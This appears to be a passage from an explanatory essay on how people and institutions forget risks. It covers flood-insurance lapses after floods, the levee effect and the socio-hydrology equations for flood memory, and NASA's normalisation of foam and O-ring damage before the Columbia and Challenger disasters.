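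People do not discount evidence this way for every danger. In *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk* (2014), Gallagher contrasts his results with Lucas Davis's study of places where the media reported unusually many cancer cases. House prices there changed as a model without forgetting predicts. The cancer cases occurred within three years, while a town's floods are spread over decades, and Gallagher suggests that people handle recent evidence better than old evidence.

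### Shorter estimates elsewhere

Other researchers have found that the effect of a flood disappears sooner. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (Atreya, Ferreira and Michel-Kerjan, 2015) covers counties in Georgia. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) covers disaster declarations nationwide, in places where insurance is voluntary. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2016) covers hurricanes and tropical storms on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) compares New York's official flood zone with the streets around it after Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

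| Study | Places and years | Rise in the year after | When the effect was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | US towns, 1990–2007 | 9% | After nine years |
| Choi and colleagues | US, where insurance is voluntary | 7% | After five years |
| Kousky | Atlantic and Gulf states, 2001–2010 | 7.2% | By three years |
| Atreya and colleagues | Georgia, 1978–2010 | Varied with damage | After three years |
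| Petkov and Ortega | New York, inside the flood zone | About 45% | After three years |
| Petkov and Ortega | New York, within 250 metres of the zone | About 85% | Not gone after nine years |

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Georgia is one state, so its estimates are noisier than national ones and stop being statistically significant sooner. Choi and colleagues found that the effect faded sooner in inland states. They also found a much larger rise when there had also been a flood the year before, so an average over all floods hides considerable variation.

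In Georgia, the increase in flood insurance after a flood shrank only slightly over three years, then fell sharply in the fourth. In the version of the model that corrects for correlation between successive years, a doubling of flood damage per person was associated with about 1.9% more policies after one year, 1.7% after two and 1.6% after three. In the fourth year the figure was 0.5%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Atreya and colleagues attribute the pattern to availability bias, but memories rarely stay almost intact for three years and then vanish in the fourth. An obligation that ends after three years would produce this kind of drop.

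*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) tracked individual policies instead of totals and found that the median new policy between 2001 and 2009 lasted two to four years. People who had made small claims kept their insurance longer. Those who had made large claims dropped it sooner, which is surprising if losses teach people to insure.

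Carrier Management reported figures that Kunreuther presented on how long buyers kept their flood insurance. Of 841,000 new policies in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, a third after four and a fifth after eight. The loss was 27% in the first year, then averaged about 23% a year over the next three years and about 12% a year over the four after that. The buyers least committed to insurance probably left first. A constant half-life of about two and a half years fits the early losses reasonably well, but it would leave only about a tenth of the policies in force after eight years.

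These short tenures are compatible with Gallagher's nine years. If the extra policies after a flood lapsed at the same pace as the 2001 policies and nobody replaced them, a 9% rise would shrink to 6.6% after one year, 3% after four and 1.8% after eight. With a standard error of one percentage point, the rise would become undetectable after about eight years.

A policy can also end because its owner sells the house. The federal records treat the next owner's policy as new. They do not separate moves from decisions to stop insuring, according to an article in Resources, a magazine on environmental policy. Among policies on single-family homes in 2012, about 38% were no more than a year or two old, but nearly 30% had lasted over six years. Half of all buyers can drop their policies quickly while a substantial minority keeps them for a long time.

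### The duty to insure

Some people buy insurance after a flood because they have to. Households in high-risk areas that accept federal disaster grants must buy flood insurance, for at least three years according to Petkov and Ortega. A drop in coverage after that may simply mean that the requirement has ended.

Kousky found that a hurricane in the previous year raised the number of policies by 7.2%, but voluntary purchases by only 1.5%. Subtracting one from the other suggests that about four fifths of the rise came from the duty to buy insurance. When the government offered households grants after a disaster, take-up rose by 5%, which again accounts for most of the increase.

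The subtraction probably overstates the duty's effect. Someone who accepted a grant and had to insure might have bought a policy anyway, but Kousky's figures include that policy among the required ones. The television results also suggest that some households insure voluntarily. Households in dry counties received no disaster grants for the distant flood, yet their insurance coverage rose by about 3%. Choi and colleagues found a 7% rise in places where insurance is voluntary, which is hard to explain by a duty that applies mainly in high-risk areas.

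Gallagher calculated that 97% of homeowners with flood insurance buy it by choice, but that figure concerns a separate law, which requires insurance for high-risk homes with federally backed mortgages. The extra policies bought after a hurricane are a small part of the total, so most of them may not be voluntary even if nearly all existing policies are.

Sandy allowed Petkov and Ortega to observe the duty more directly, because flood victims with different obligations bought different kinds of policy. Their working paper, *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024), estimates that a census tract entirely in the flood zone gained about 290 policies in 2013, on top of the 644 it had in 2010. Between 50% and 70% of the increase in the zone came from group policies, a cheap kind that the government ties to disaster grants. When these expired after three years,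 households had to pay substantially more for an ordinary policy to stay insured, and most dropped out.

They may not have forgotten the storm. Insurance was already common in the zone before Sandy, so people there may have learned little from the flood. The higher price could also have led people to drop cover they still wanted. When a later reform tied premiums more closely to each property's risk, the number of policies that owners chose not to renew rose from 31,000 to 84,000 a year, according to Econofact, a site where economists explain policy research.

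No law required people just outside the zone to buy flood insurance. Sandy flooded about 32% of the buildings in the strip extending 250 metres out from the zone's edge, compared with 87% inside the zone. A tract lying entirely in this strip gained about 94 policies in 2013 and still had most of that gain in 2021, when the data end. Nearly all the new policies were of a type that cost around $400 a year and was open only to homes outside the zone with few past claims. Insurance rose where houses had flooded and hardly at all farther away.

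Petkov and Ortega conclude that the flood taught these homeowners that they were at risk, many of them perhaps for the first time. This is plausible, but low prices must have made it easier to act on the lesson year after year. New draft flood maps in 2013 also placed some of the same houses in the high-risk zone. The researchers found no larger rise among people who bought after the maps came out than among those who bought before, though they say their tests are not conclusive. The result comes from one exceptional storm in one city, so it does not show that unexpected floods usually have lasting effects.

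The government has enforced its insurance requirements unevenly. Flood victims who receive a subsidised federal loan instead of a grant must show that they are insured when they get the money, but they typically drop the policy after a year, according to Petkov and Ortega. Compliance with the mortgage rule has also been poor. After a 1998 flood in northern Vermont, federal officials found that 84% of homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, and that 45% of those uninsured owners had been legally required to buy it, according to *People Get Ready* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. *Flood Underinsurance* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that many households inside the official flood zones still had too little cover, which suggests that compliance remains a problem.

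Policies last longer in the high-risk zones, where the mortgage rule applies. In the 2012 figures in Resources, 35 to 41% of policies in those zones had lasted more than six years, compared with about 23% in the lowest-risk areas. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to the rule, because people in the high-risk zones also face more floods.

Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose multi-year insurance contracts attached to the property, and want banks to enforce the mortgage rule more strictly. Longer contracts would give people fewer chances to let their cover lapse, and a contract tied to the house would survive a sale. Gallagher thinks locking in the higher level of insurance after a flood would probably benefit homeowners, but he is cautious because premiums are above the expected damage, and some people who buy after watching a distant flood on television may be buying more insurance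 than they need.

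## Levees, and the equations that describe flood memory

A levee keeps protecting people after they stop thinking about floods, unlike flood insurance, which a household has to renew every year. Researchers usually trace the levee effect to the American geographer Gilbert White, whose *Human Adjustment to Floods* came out in 1945. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, White and others showed that many engineered defences were inadequate and that some made places more vulnerable. White wanted people to rely less on controlling rivers and more on learning to live with them.

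White later led a study of how American cities had spread over their floodplains. Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks* reports its main finding, that average annual flood losses had risen even though the country had spent $4 billion on reducing flood danger in the 21 years after 1936. The rise alone does not prove White's point, since the country had also grown richer and had more to lose everywhere. The levee effect is the narrower claim that people put up some of the extra buildings only because of the levee.

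### From frequent floods to rare ones

Suppose a river floods a town every ten years or so, and the townspeople build a levee. The levee holds back ordinary floods, so people gradually stop worrying and build on the land by the water, which is flat, fertile and close to transport. In the United States, they may also lose the reminder of paying for flood insurance, which the mortgage rule no longer requires behind a levee that the government has accredited. When a flood overtops the levee, it destroys far more than the old floods did. The survivors usually build a higher levee, and the town starts growing again.

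*Socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Occhiobello, a town on the Po in northern Italy. Its population grew as the levees rose. In 1951 a levee failed, the river flooded the town and the population dropped sharply. People then built higher levees, and growth resumed.

Levees can also make floods higher, because water that once spread over the fields stays between the banks. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite a study of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa, which found that levees had raised high water levels abruptly and generally by a large amount.

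*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, where new levees went up in 1964 and many people moved in behind them. In November 1970 a cyclone drove water over the levees and about 6,000 people died. But that cyclone killed hundreds of thousands of people across the region, so it is hard to say how many of the 6,000 would have lived without the levees.

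People also build behind levees for reasons other than forgetting, as some residents of Taro and its neighbouring districts did, but the equations below mainly describe forgetting.

### The equations

The 2013 model follows an imaginary town, WetTown, for 2,000 years. It tracks the town's size, its distance from the river, the height of its levees and its people's awareness of floods. The simplified version that Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, published in 2015 is easier to work through. It has these variables:

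- W is the height of the river in a flood, in metres, before any effect of levees.
- H is the height of the levee.
- D is the density of settlement on the floodplain, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full).
- M is the community's memory of floods.
- F is the share of the settlement that a flood damages, from 0 to 1.

The first equation gives the damage. A levee raises the water by a fraction ξ of its own height, so the actual water level is W + ξH. If that is no higher than the levee, F is zero. If the water comes over the top,

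F = 1 − exp(−(W + ξH) / a)

where a is 10 metres and ξ is 0.2. Deeper water damages a larger share of the town, but with diminishing effect.

After a flood, a society that relies on levees raises them by

R = ε(W + ξH − H)

which is the height by which the water exceeded the levee, multiplied by a safety factor ε of 1.1. The authors call this a technological society. A "green" society never builds levees, so its R is always zero. Between floods the levee wears down at a rate κ, so that dH/dt = −κH, but the 2015 version sets κ so low that the wear hardly matters.

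The density of settlement changes between floods according to

dD/dt = ρ(1 − D(1 + cM))

where ρ is 0.03 a year and c, which expresses how strongly people act on what they remember, is 5. If nobody remembers a flood, the floodplain gradually fills up. If memory stayed constant, density would settle at 1/(1 + cM), so a memory of 0.2 would keep the floodplain half empty. A flood immediately removes a share F of the settlement, which means that D falls by F·D.

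Memory rises by the same amount, F·D, because people remember a flood in proportion to what they lost. Between floods it decays:

dM/dt = −μM

This is the exponential decay described earlier, with a baseline of zero. In the 2013 version, μ is 0.05 a year, which gives a half-life of 13.9 years, although the authors round it to about 15. In the 2015 version, μ is 0.06 and the half-life is 11.6 years. The authors also tried values of μ from 0.24 down to 0.015, which give half-lives from about 3 years to 46.

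The 2013 version also has a term for false security. If the town raises its levees after a flood, people feel half the shock they otherwise would. Raising the levees therefore weakens memory both by reassuring people immediately and by stopping the small floods that would have reminded them. The 2015 version keeps only the second effect.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues modeled both societies under the same series of gradually rising floods. In the 2015 paper, the technological society stayed dry from 1955 to 2045 and then lost about 70% in one flood in 2048. The green society flooded more often but lost only 5 to 25% each time. When people forgot faster, the technological society's losses grew.

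### Two towns over sixty years

A shorter example shows where such a result comes from. Two towns start with a density of 0.5 and no memory of floods. Both have a 5-metre flood in year 0, 3-metre floods in years 15, 30 and 45, and an 8-metre flood in year 60. One town builds a levee after the first flood and the other never does. All other values come from the 2015 model.

The first flood damages 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, of each town. Each town loses 0.39 × 0.5, or about 0.20, so its memory starts at 0.20. The levee is 1.1 × 5, or 5.5 metres high. It raises every later flood by 1.1 metres, so it holds back any flood below 4.4 metres, but would not hold back a repeat of the flood that prompted it. The table gives memory and density just before each flood.

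| Year | Flood | Memory, no levee | Memory, levee | Density, no levee | Density, levee | Loss, no levee | Loss, levee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 m | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 3 m | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 m | 0.082 | 0.033 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 45 | 3 m | 0.085 | 0.013 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 60 | 8 m | 0.086 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

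In year 60 the town with the levee loses 80% more than the town without one. A little of the difference comes from higher water, since the levee raises the flood to 9.1 metres and the damaged share from 55% to 60%. Most of it comes from higher density. If the people behind the levee had never forgotten the first flood, the density in year 60 would have been 0.50 and the loss 0.30, only slightly more than in the town without a levee.

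Over the full sixty years, however, the town with the levee lost less (0.68 in total, compared with 0.84) and had more people living on good land for most of that time. Whether the levee was a mistake therefore depends on whether one large loss is worse than several small ones that add up to more. It may well be, since Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that recovery takes much longer once a society loses more than about 60% of its population.

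### Memory just before the next flood

What matters for the damage is how much people remember just before a flood arrives. Suppose that shocks of size s come every T years, and call the memory just before each shock x. The shock lifts memory to x + s, which then decays for T years. Once the pattern has settled down, memory returns to the same level each time, so

x = (x + s) · exp(−μT)

and therefore

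x = s · exp(−μT) / (1 − exp(−μT))

The town without a levee provides a check on the formula. Its small floods came 15 years apart, and each added about 0.13 to memory. With μ at 0.06, the formula gives a memory of 0.685 × 0.13, or 0.09, which is close to the value in the table.

The next table gives x as a multiple of s. The middle column uses the half-life from the 2015 model, and the other two use half-lives near the ends of the range tested with that model.

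| Years between shocks | Three-year half-life | 11.6-year half-life | 46-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.86 | 12.8 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 60 | less than 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

If shocks come faster than people forget them, memory accumulates and x is larger than a single shock. If they come much more slowly, almost no memory is left between them. With a half-life of 11.6 years, a flood that comes every 60 years would have to be 24 times as large as one that comes every 15 to leave the same memory just before the next flood. No shock can exceed 1 in this model, so if a town loses 13% in a flood every 15 years, no flood that comes every 60 years could sustain as much memory.

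Average memory over a full cycle is s/(μT), so a town whose floods are four times as large and four times as rare has the same average as the other town. But just before the next flood, its memory is only a sixth of the other town's. If large floods really do come decades apart, people remember a disaster well in the years right after it, when they need the memory least.

Suppose a river floods every 15 years and every fourth flood is large. If small floods add 0.13 to memory and large ones add 0.27, the memory just before a large flood is about 0.093. Small floods supply more than nine tenths of that, so a levee that stops only the small floods reduces it to 0.008.

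The formula does not require the shocks to do any damage. The false alarms on Simeulue could keep memory high, and so could near-misses at an AI company, provided people there take them as warnings.

### Memory, risk-taking and trust

More memory is not always better in these models. Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, used the 2013 version to vary how long a community remembers floods, how much risk it accepts and how much it trusts new levees. They ran 1,000 random series of floods for each combination. The share of memory that remained after an average gap between floods ranged from 1% to 99%.

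Communities that forgot floods quickly and accepted a lot of risk settled by the river and collapsed, no matter how much they trusted their levees. Communities that remembered floods for a long time and distrusted their levees also collapsed, because they moved so far from the river that their economies shrank. The communities that grew reliably were between these extremes. Communities with levees needed a longer memory to prosper than those without, as one would expect if levees take away reminders of flooding.

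Viglione and colleagues conclude that trust in levees does harm only when people also forget floods quickly and take large risks. They found that when people remember floods for a long time, trust helps because it keeps frightened people from abandoning good land.

The model's finding that too much memory ruins a town depends on the assumption that growth slows with distance from the river and turns negative beyond a fixed point. That may be reasonable for a medieval trading town but not for a modern city with a railway. The more general point, that caution has drawbacks and people can be too cautious, does not depend on the model.

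The timing of the floods also mattered. Two simulated towns had the same settings, but one grew and the other shrank. Floods were spread fairly evenly in the town that grew, while the other had long quiet periods when it was still small, so its people forgot, moved close to the water and later suffered heavy damage. An observer who saw only one of these towns could easily attribute its success or failure to its policies, when the cause was the timing of the floods.

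### How much of the model comes from data

Nobody fitted the decay rate in these models to measurements of memory. Di Baldassarre and colleagues took their parameters from the literature, and the 2015 paper cites the team's own earlier work for the rate of memory loss. The 2013 paper presents the model as an "educated hypothesis", not as a way to predict what happens in a particular place.

The paper does give some evidence for the form of the memory equation. In a survey of 400 people living in flood-prone areas, 90% named previous floods as the main reason they were aware of the risk, and 5% mentioned official information. This supports the assumption that floods create memory, but doesn't show how fast that memory decays. The paper also accepts the criticism that the media and campaigners can change how much people worry between floods.

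The 11.6-year half-life is close to the rough estimate of twelve years for the Czech villages, but much longer than the two to four years that the median American household keeps a new flood policy. These are different behaviours, so there may be no single correct μ. A constant μ is also a simplification, since people probably forget a catastrophic flood more slowly than a minor one.

Ciullo, Viglione and colleagues (2017), in *Socio-hydrological modelling of flood-risk dynamics*, compared the 2015 model with records from Bangladesh and Rome, using Bangladesh as an example of a green society and Rome as an example of a technological one. In Bangladesh, a flood in 2007 did half as much damage as one of similar size in the early 1970s, and the model reproduced the decline. But Bangladesh also introduced better forecasts and warnings, and more of its people went to school. Ferdous and colleagues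 cite both as reasons fewer people die in floods there now.

In Rome, the Tiber reached 17.22 metres above sea level in December 1870, the highest flood in two centuries. The city then built its river walls above that level and has had no major flood losses since, while the population beside the river has grown. The model reproduces this too, with flood memory falling almost to zero. But Ciullo and colleagues had data only on population, water levels and wall height, so the fall in memory is a model output, not a measurement. Rome also became the capital of Italy within months of the flood, which would have made it grow whether or not people remembered the flood.

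Ciullo and colleagues say that such models are meant to capture the essential behaviour of a system, not to fit data. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the match with Rome is weak evidence for the forgetting mechanism. Many models in which people build on protected land would produce the same curve.

In their simulations, as in the sixty-year example above, societies with levees lost much less per year on average but far more in each flood that got through.

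### The embankment on the Jamuna

The Jamuna in Bangladesh offers a better test because people have lived with different levels of protection along the same river since the 1960s. The west bank has an embankment, which the authorities maintain better in some places than others, and the east bank has none. Ferdous and colleagues compared population records and flood deaths in two towns and two rural areas.

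Sirajganj and Gaibandha, both towns on the west bank, grew at similar rates before the embankment. Afterwards Sirajganj, where engineers strengthened the defences in the 1990s, grew much faster. The team also compared two other districts on opposite banks. The protected one had 1,730 people per square kilometre and was adding 22 a year, while the unprotected one had 1,100 and was adding 10. Those are growth rates of about 1.3% and 0.9% a year, so the gap is smaller in relative terms than in absolute terms.

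These results fit the levee effect, but they could also arise because governments tend to protect places that are already growing. The two towns grew similarly before the embankment was built, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation there. The comparison does not show that people behind the embankment had forgotten the river, since they may have preferred the safer side. Population also rose on the unprotected bank, whereas the model of a green society might suggest that repeated flooding would drive people away.

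In 2017 the Jamuna reached its highest recorded level. Three people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and one per 100,000 in the unprotected one. In the towns, two per 100,000 died in the more protected one and one per 100,000 in the other. The share of land under water was similar on the two banks, at 59% and 55%, so more extensive flooding does not explain the difference in death rates.

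However, these rates represent only about three deaths among the protected rural area's roughly 111,000 inhabitants and one or two among the unprotected area's 146,000. A single fatal accident could have reversed the result. Ferdous and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to complacency, but they note that the differences are small and that literacy and access to electricity varied between the areas, and they advise caution in using the results. The study provides reasonable evidence that people settle behind levees, but almost none that levees make them more likely to die.

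### Europe since 1950

Floods in Europe's rich, well-defended countries have mostly not become steadily more destructive, which suggests that the levee effect does not dominate everywhere. Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*, studied 1,729 floods in 37 countries between 1950 and 2020. Flood deaths fell almost fivefold between the 1950s and the 2010s. Economic losses nearly doubled, from €37 billion to €71 billion a decade, but fell by about two thirds as a share of the economy.

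The team simulated each flood as it happened and again with one factor held at its 1950 level. Economic growth raised losses by 270%, to 3.7 times what they would otherwise have been. Lower vulnerability, meaning a smaller loss when water reaches people and property, cut them by 63%. Paprotny and colleagues attribute this drop to early warnings, emergency planning, sturdier or better-prepared buildings, experience of earlier floods and changes in the makeup of the economy. If the effects of growth and lower vulnerability multiply, losses were about 1.4 times what they would have been with neither change. Better flood defences offset part of that remaining increase.

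Much of this improvement does not depend on residents remembering the last flood. A warning system, for example, works for someone who moved to the town last year. The levee models leave this out, because in them only a higher levee or fewer people living behind it can reduce damage.

The study is not a direct test of the levee effect, because most of the growth in exposure came from general increases in population and wealth, which would have happened without levees. Paprotny and colleagues separated out the effect of local changes in land use and in the make-up of the economy, which raised economic losses by only 6% and reduced deaths by 5%. If levees had drawn much building onto Europe's floodplains, we might expect a larger rise in losses.

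But the study includes only floods that happened. It leaves out floods that defences prevented completely, so it understates the benefit of levees. It also leaves out towns that have grown for decades behind levees that have not yet failed, where the levee effect would have built up unseen.

### Dutch dikes after 1953

The Netherlands has more of its people and wealth behind dikes than almost any other country. On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke the dikes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. A government commission then based the height of the dikes on the probability of a flood and the damage it would do. For the coast of Holland, it chose a design water level that the sea would reach once in 10,000 years on average.

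In 1996 a new law set safety standards for the main dikes and required their managers to check them, every five years at first and now every twelve. These mandated reviews take place whether or not anybody is worried.

The technological society in the equations, by contrast, looks at its levee only after water has come over the top. A fixed schedule could help, because public support for maintenance fades with memory, much faster than the levee wears down. In the 2013 model's faster-wearing case, a levee loses about 3.5% of its height in twelve years. With the half-life from the 2015 model, people lose half of their memory over the same period. Few people would notice the slow wear after that. Ciullo and colleagues found that risk rises significantly as soon as a worn levee falls below the highest possible flood.

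It is harder to establish whether the legal duty kept Dutch investment going as worry fell. The duty began when worry was unusually high. The Meuse flooded in 1993 and 1995, and that second year the authorities also evacuated about a quarter of a million people along the branches of the Rhine, where the dikes held. Spending in the following years could have come from fear as easily as from the law. A convincing test would compare dike spending with surveys of public worry over several decades without major floods, ideally in both the Netherlands and a country with similar rivers but no such duty.

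The European figures suggest what may happen without one. Paprotny and colleagues found that better flood protection increasingly reduced losses until the 1970s, but that progress seems to have stalled since the 1980s. Fading worry could explain the stall, but so could countries building their most valuable defences first. The figures also combine countries with very different laws.

The duty plausibly sustains Dutch investment and very probably sustains the inspections, but it does not stop people from building behind the dikes. Di Baldassarre and colleagues list the Netherlands since 1954 as a case of the levee effect, because the dikes rose while the population and property behind them grew remarkably. The country has begun to give some land back to its rivers, which reduces the danger in a way that checking the dikes cannot.

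## NASA and the space shuttle's foam strikes

NASA reviewed the space shuttle's known faults before every launch, but it still lost a shuttle to a hazard that had been visible since the first flight. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

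The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) went through two decades of NASA's review papers and traced how officials had classified foam damage each time it occurred. These classifications are an unusually direct record of an institution losing its caution.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

NASA covered the shuttle's external tank with foam to keep its liquid hydrogen and oxygen cold. The original design rules forbade the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. These rules had to be strict because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and panels only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny falling one foot.

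Debris damaged Columbia so badly on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had known how much debris the external fuel tank would shed. But foam kept falling, and cameras recorded it on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Shuttles came home with an average of 143 marks in their tiles.

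Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, near where the front of the shuttle joined the tank. When NASA noticed a loss like this, it normally declared an "in-flight anomaly", which required a named part of the agency to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. The table lists some of the main cases.

| Flight | Date | Damage | How NASA dealt with it |
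|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19-by-12-inch piece of the ramp lost | Repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Gaps in the foam up to 28 inches wide, one reaching the ramp | Made small holes to let trapped gas escape |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26-by-10-inch piece of the ramp lost; largest area of tile damage so far | One office called it an accepted risk, another no safety issue |
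| STS-56 | April 1993 | Tile damage over a large area | Called it "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| STS-87 | November 1997 | 308 hits, 109 of them over an inch | Tried fixes over nine flights, later accepted the risk |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp lost | Declared no anomaly and flew again before finding the cause |

The design rule did not change during these years, but officials changed how they described breaches of it. In 1990 they began to call foam damage a "turnaround issue", meaning that it required repair time between flights. NASA had tried to preserve the lesson of the 1986 Challenger accident by introducing the term "in-family" for familiar problems, so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Familiar problems then got less attention, and every foam strike made foam more familiar, so the reform helped to hide the cause of the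 next accident.

After STS-112, NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had done for every other known loss of foam from the ramp. The programme's managers refused and instead gave the tank's engineers until 5 December 2002 to find the cause, although the next launch was due on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight as well.

At the review before the next launch, the manager responsible for the tank argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp area would not shed foam. Its calculation covered 61 flights and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, so one loss among 122 ramps would give that figure. The right ramp had never visibly lost foam. The board counted seven losses from the left ramp, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights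 with good enough pictures, or about one flight in ten.

The safe landings were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. Most of the 112 flights had no known ramp foam loss, so they provided little evidence of what such a loss would do. Only six flights before Columbia's final flight are known to have lost ramp foam. If one such loss in ten were fatal, there would still have been a 53% chance of all six landing safely (0.9^6). Yet if one flight in ten lost ramp foam, an average of one flight in a hundred would end in a fatal accident, and the chance of at least one such accident in 113 flights would be about two in three.

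### The warning of 1988

NASA had already come close to losing a shuttle to debris. On 2 December 1988, two months after flights resumed following Challenger, material from the nose of a booster rocket hit the shuttle Atlantis during the launch of STS-27R. The next day Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The commander said Atlantis looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. It landed with 707 marks and one tile missing. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate over an antenna. The commander later told the board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

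Analysts also found the strike on Columbia on the second day of its flight. This time managers did not ask the crew to look. Columbia carried no robotic arm. Engineers asked for pictures from the Defense Department, but managers stopped the request. The board cites the contrast as evidence that the shuttle programme lacked institutional memory.

The fourteen years between the two flights can't be used to estimate the half-life of NASA's memory, because NASA never learned part of the lesson. The 1988 investigators recommended that NASA look for design changes to eliminate sources of debris. They also observed that attention to tile damage rose and fell with its severity, and that better records would make trends easier to see. NASA improved the booster material and closed the case but did not improve the records.

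Staff turnover explains some of the loss, though perhaps less than one might expect. NASA's own shuttle staff fell from 4,031 in 1991 to 1,718 in 2002, so at least 57% of the people there in 1991 had left the programme. But NASA also froze hiring for most of the 1990s. With fewer newcomers, many of the people handling foam in 2002 probably had long experience of it, and that experience made foam seem safe.

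### How long the Challenger reforms lasted

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger disaster, told NASA to change its equipment and its organisation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts that many of the organisational changes lapsed within about ten years.

| Date | Change | Years after Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | Flights resume with a redesigned booster joint | 2.7 |
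| Early 1991 | NASA aims to cut shuttle costs by 3–5% a year for five years | 5 |
| March 1995 | An advisory committee under Christopher Kraft calls the shuttle "mature and reliable" | 9 |
| February 1996 | Control of the programme returns from headquarters to the Johnson Space Center | 10 |
| October 1996 | A private company takes over much of the work, including many inspections | 10.7 |
| October 2002 | NASA decides to fly on before explaining the loss of foam on STS-112 | 16.7 |

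The 1991 cost target was partly a reaction to the belief that NASA had gone too far after Challenger, for example by adding layers of safety inspection. That belief may have been right. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the first cuts came mainly from greater efficiency and did not significantly affect what the programme could do. Later cuts went deeper. Shuttle spending lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and by early 2000 NASA's leaders had concluded that they had let too many people go.

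The return of control to Johnson is the clearest evidence of how long a single reform lasted. NASA had moved the shuttle programme to headquarters after Challenger because poor communication between its centres had contributed to the accident. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that moving it back would restore the flawed structure. He said the headquarters arrangement had worked for ten years without a mishap and there was no reason to change it. He lost the argument and resigned. Supporters of the change could read the same ten years as proof that the shuttle no longer needed such close control.

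Opponents of this decision reminded NASA's leaders of Challenger, in writing and in person, so "forgetting" does not describe it well. A standing safety panel warned in May 1995 that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". That August, a senior engineer wrote to the president about plans to remove the double checks on the shuttle's preparation for flight. The leaders heard these warnings and judged that they could save money without losing safety. They made that judgment openly, whereas NASA lost the lesson about foam through small changes in how it labeled foam strikes, which hardly anyone debated.

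The Rogers Commission also recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each space centre in charge of its own safety staff, so the reform was weak from the start. The redesigned booster joint, however, never caused an accident. Managers could move an office or cut a budget without changing the joint, and it protected even crews who knew nothing of its history.

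### Precedent or pressure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described this pattern before Columbia's last flight. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called it the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from the rules because nothing bad has followed. Challenger broke apart because hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in a booster joint. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, and each time engineers had concluded that the joint could tolerate it.

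Normalisation works through precedent. The design allows no damage, but some occurs. Engineers study it, decide that the vehicle can withstand it and clear the next flight. When similar damage recurs, it seems to confirm their analysis, although it still contradicts the design. Engineers can then accept slightly worse damage because it differs little from what they accepted before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this growing body of accepted damage to an elastic waistband. All of this can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule or believing that they are gambling.

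Precedent also stops people from collecting the evidence that could overturn it. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three unusually cold nights, engineers found that hot gas had passed the first O-ring and reached the second. They realised they needed data on how cold affected O-rings, but the work had low priority because NASA had already classed the problem as tolerable. A year later, on the eve of Challenger's launch in even colder weather, they could not prove that the cold was dangerous. Columbia's engineers could not prove the danger either, because NASA had never tested what ramp foam would do to the edge of a wing. In both cases, managers expected proof that flying was unsafe, although the usual rule was to require proof that it was safe.

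A plainer explanation is that NASA had too little money and too many deadlines. Its managers wanted to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, in February 2004, and each delay to a shuttle flight put that date at risk. This gave them a motive to call a problem minor, regardless of precedent.

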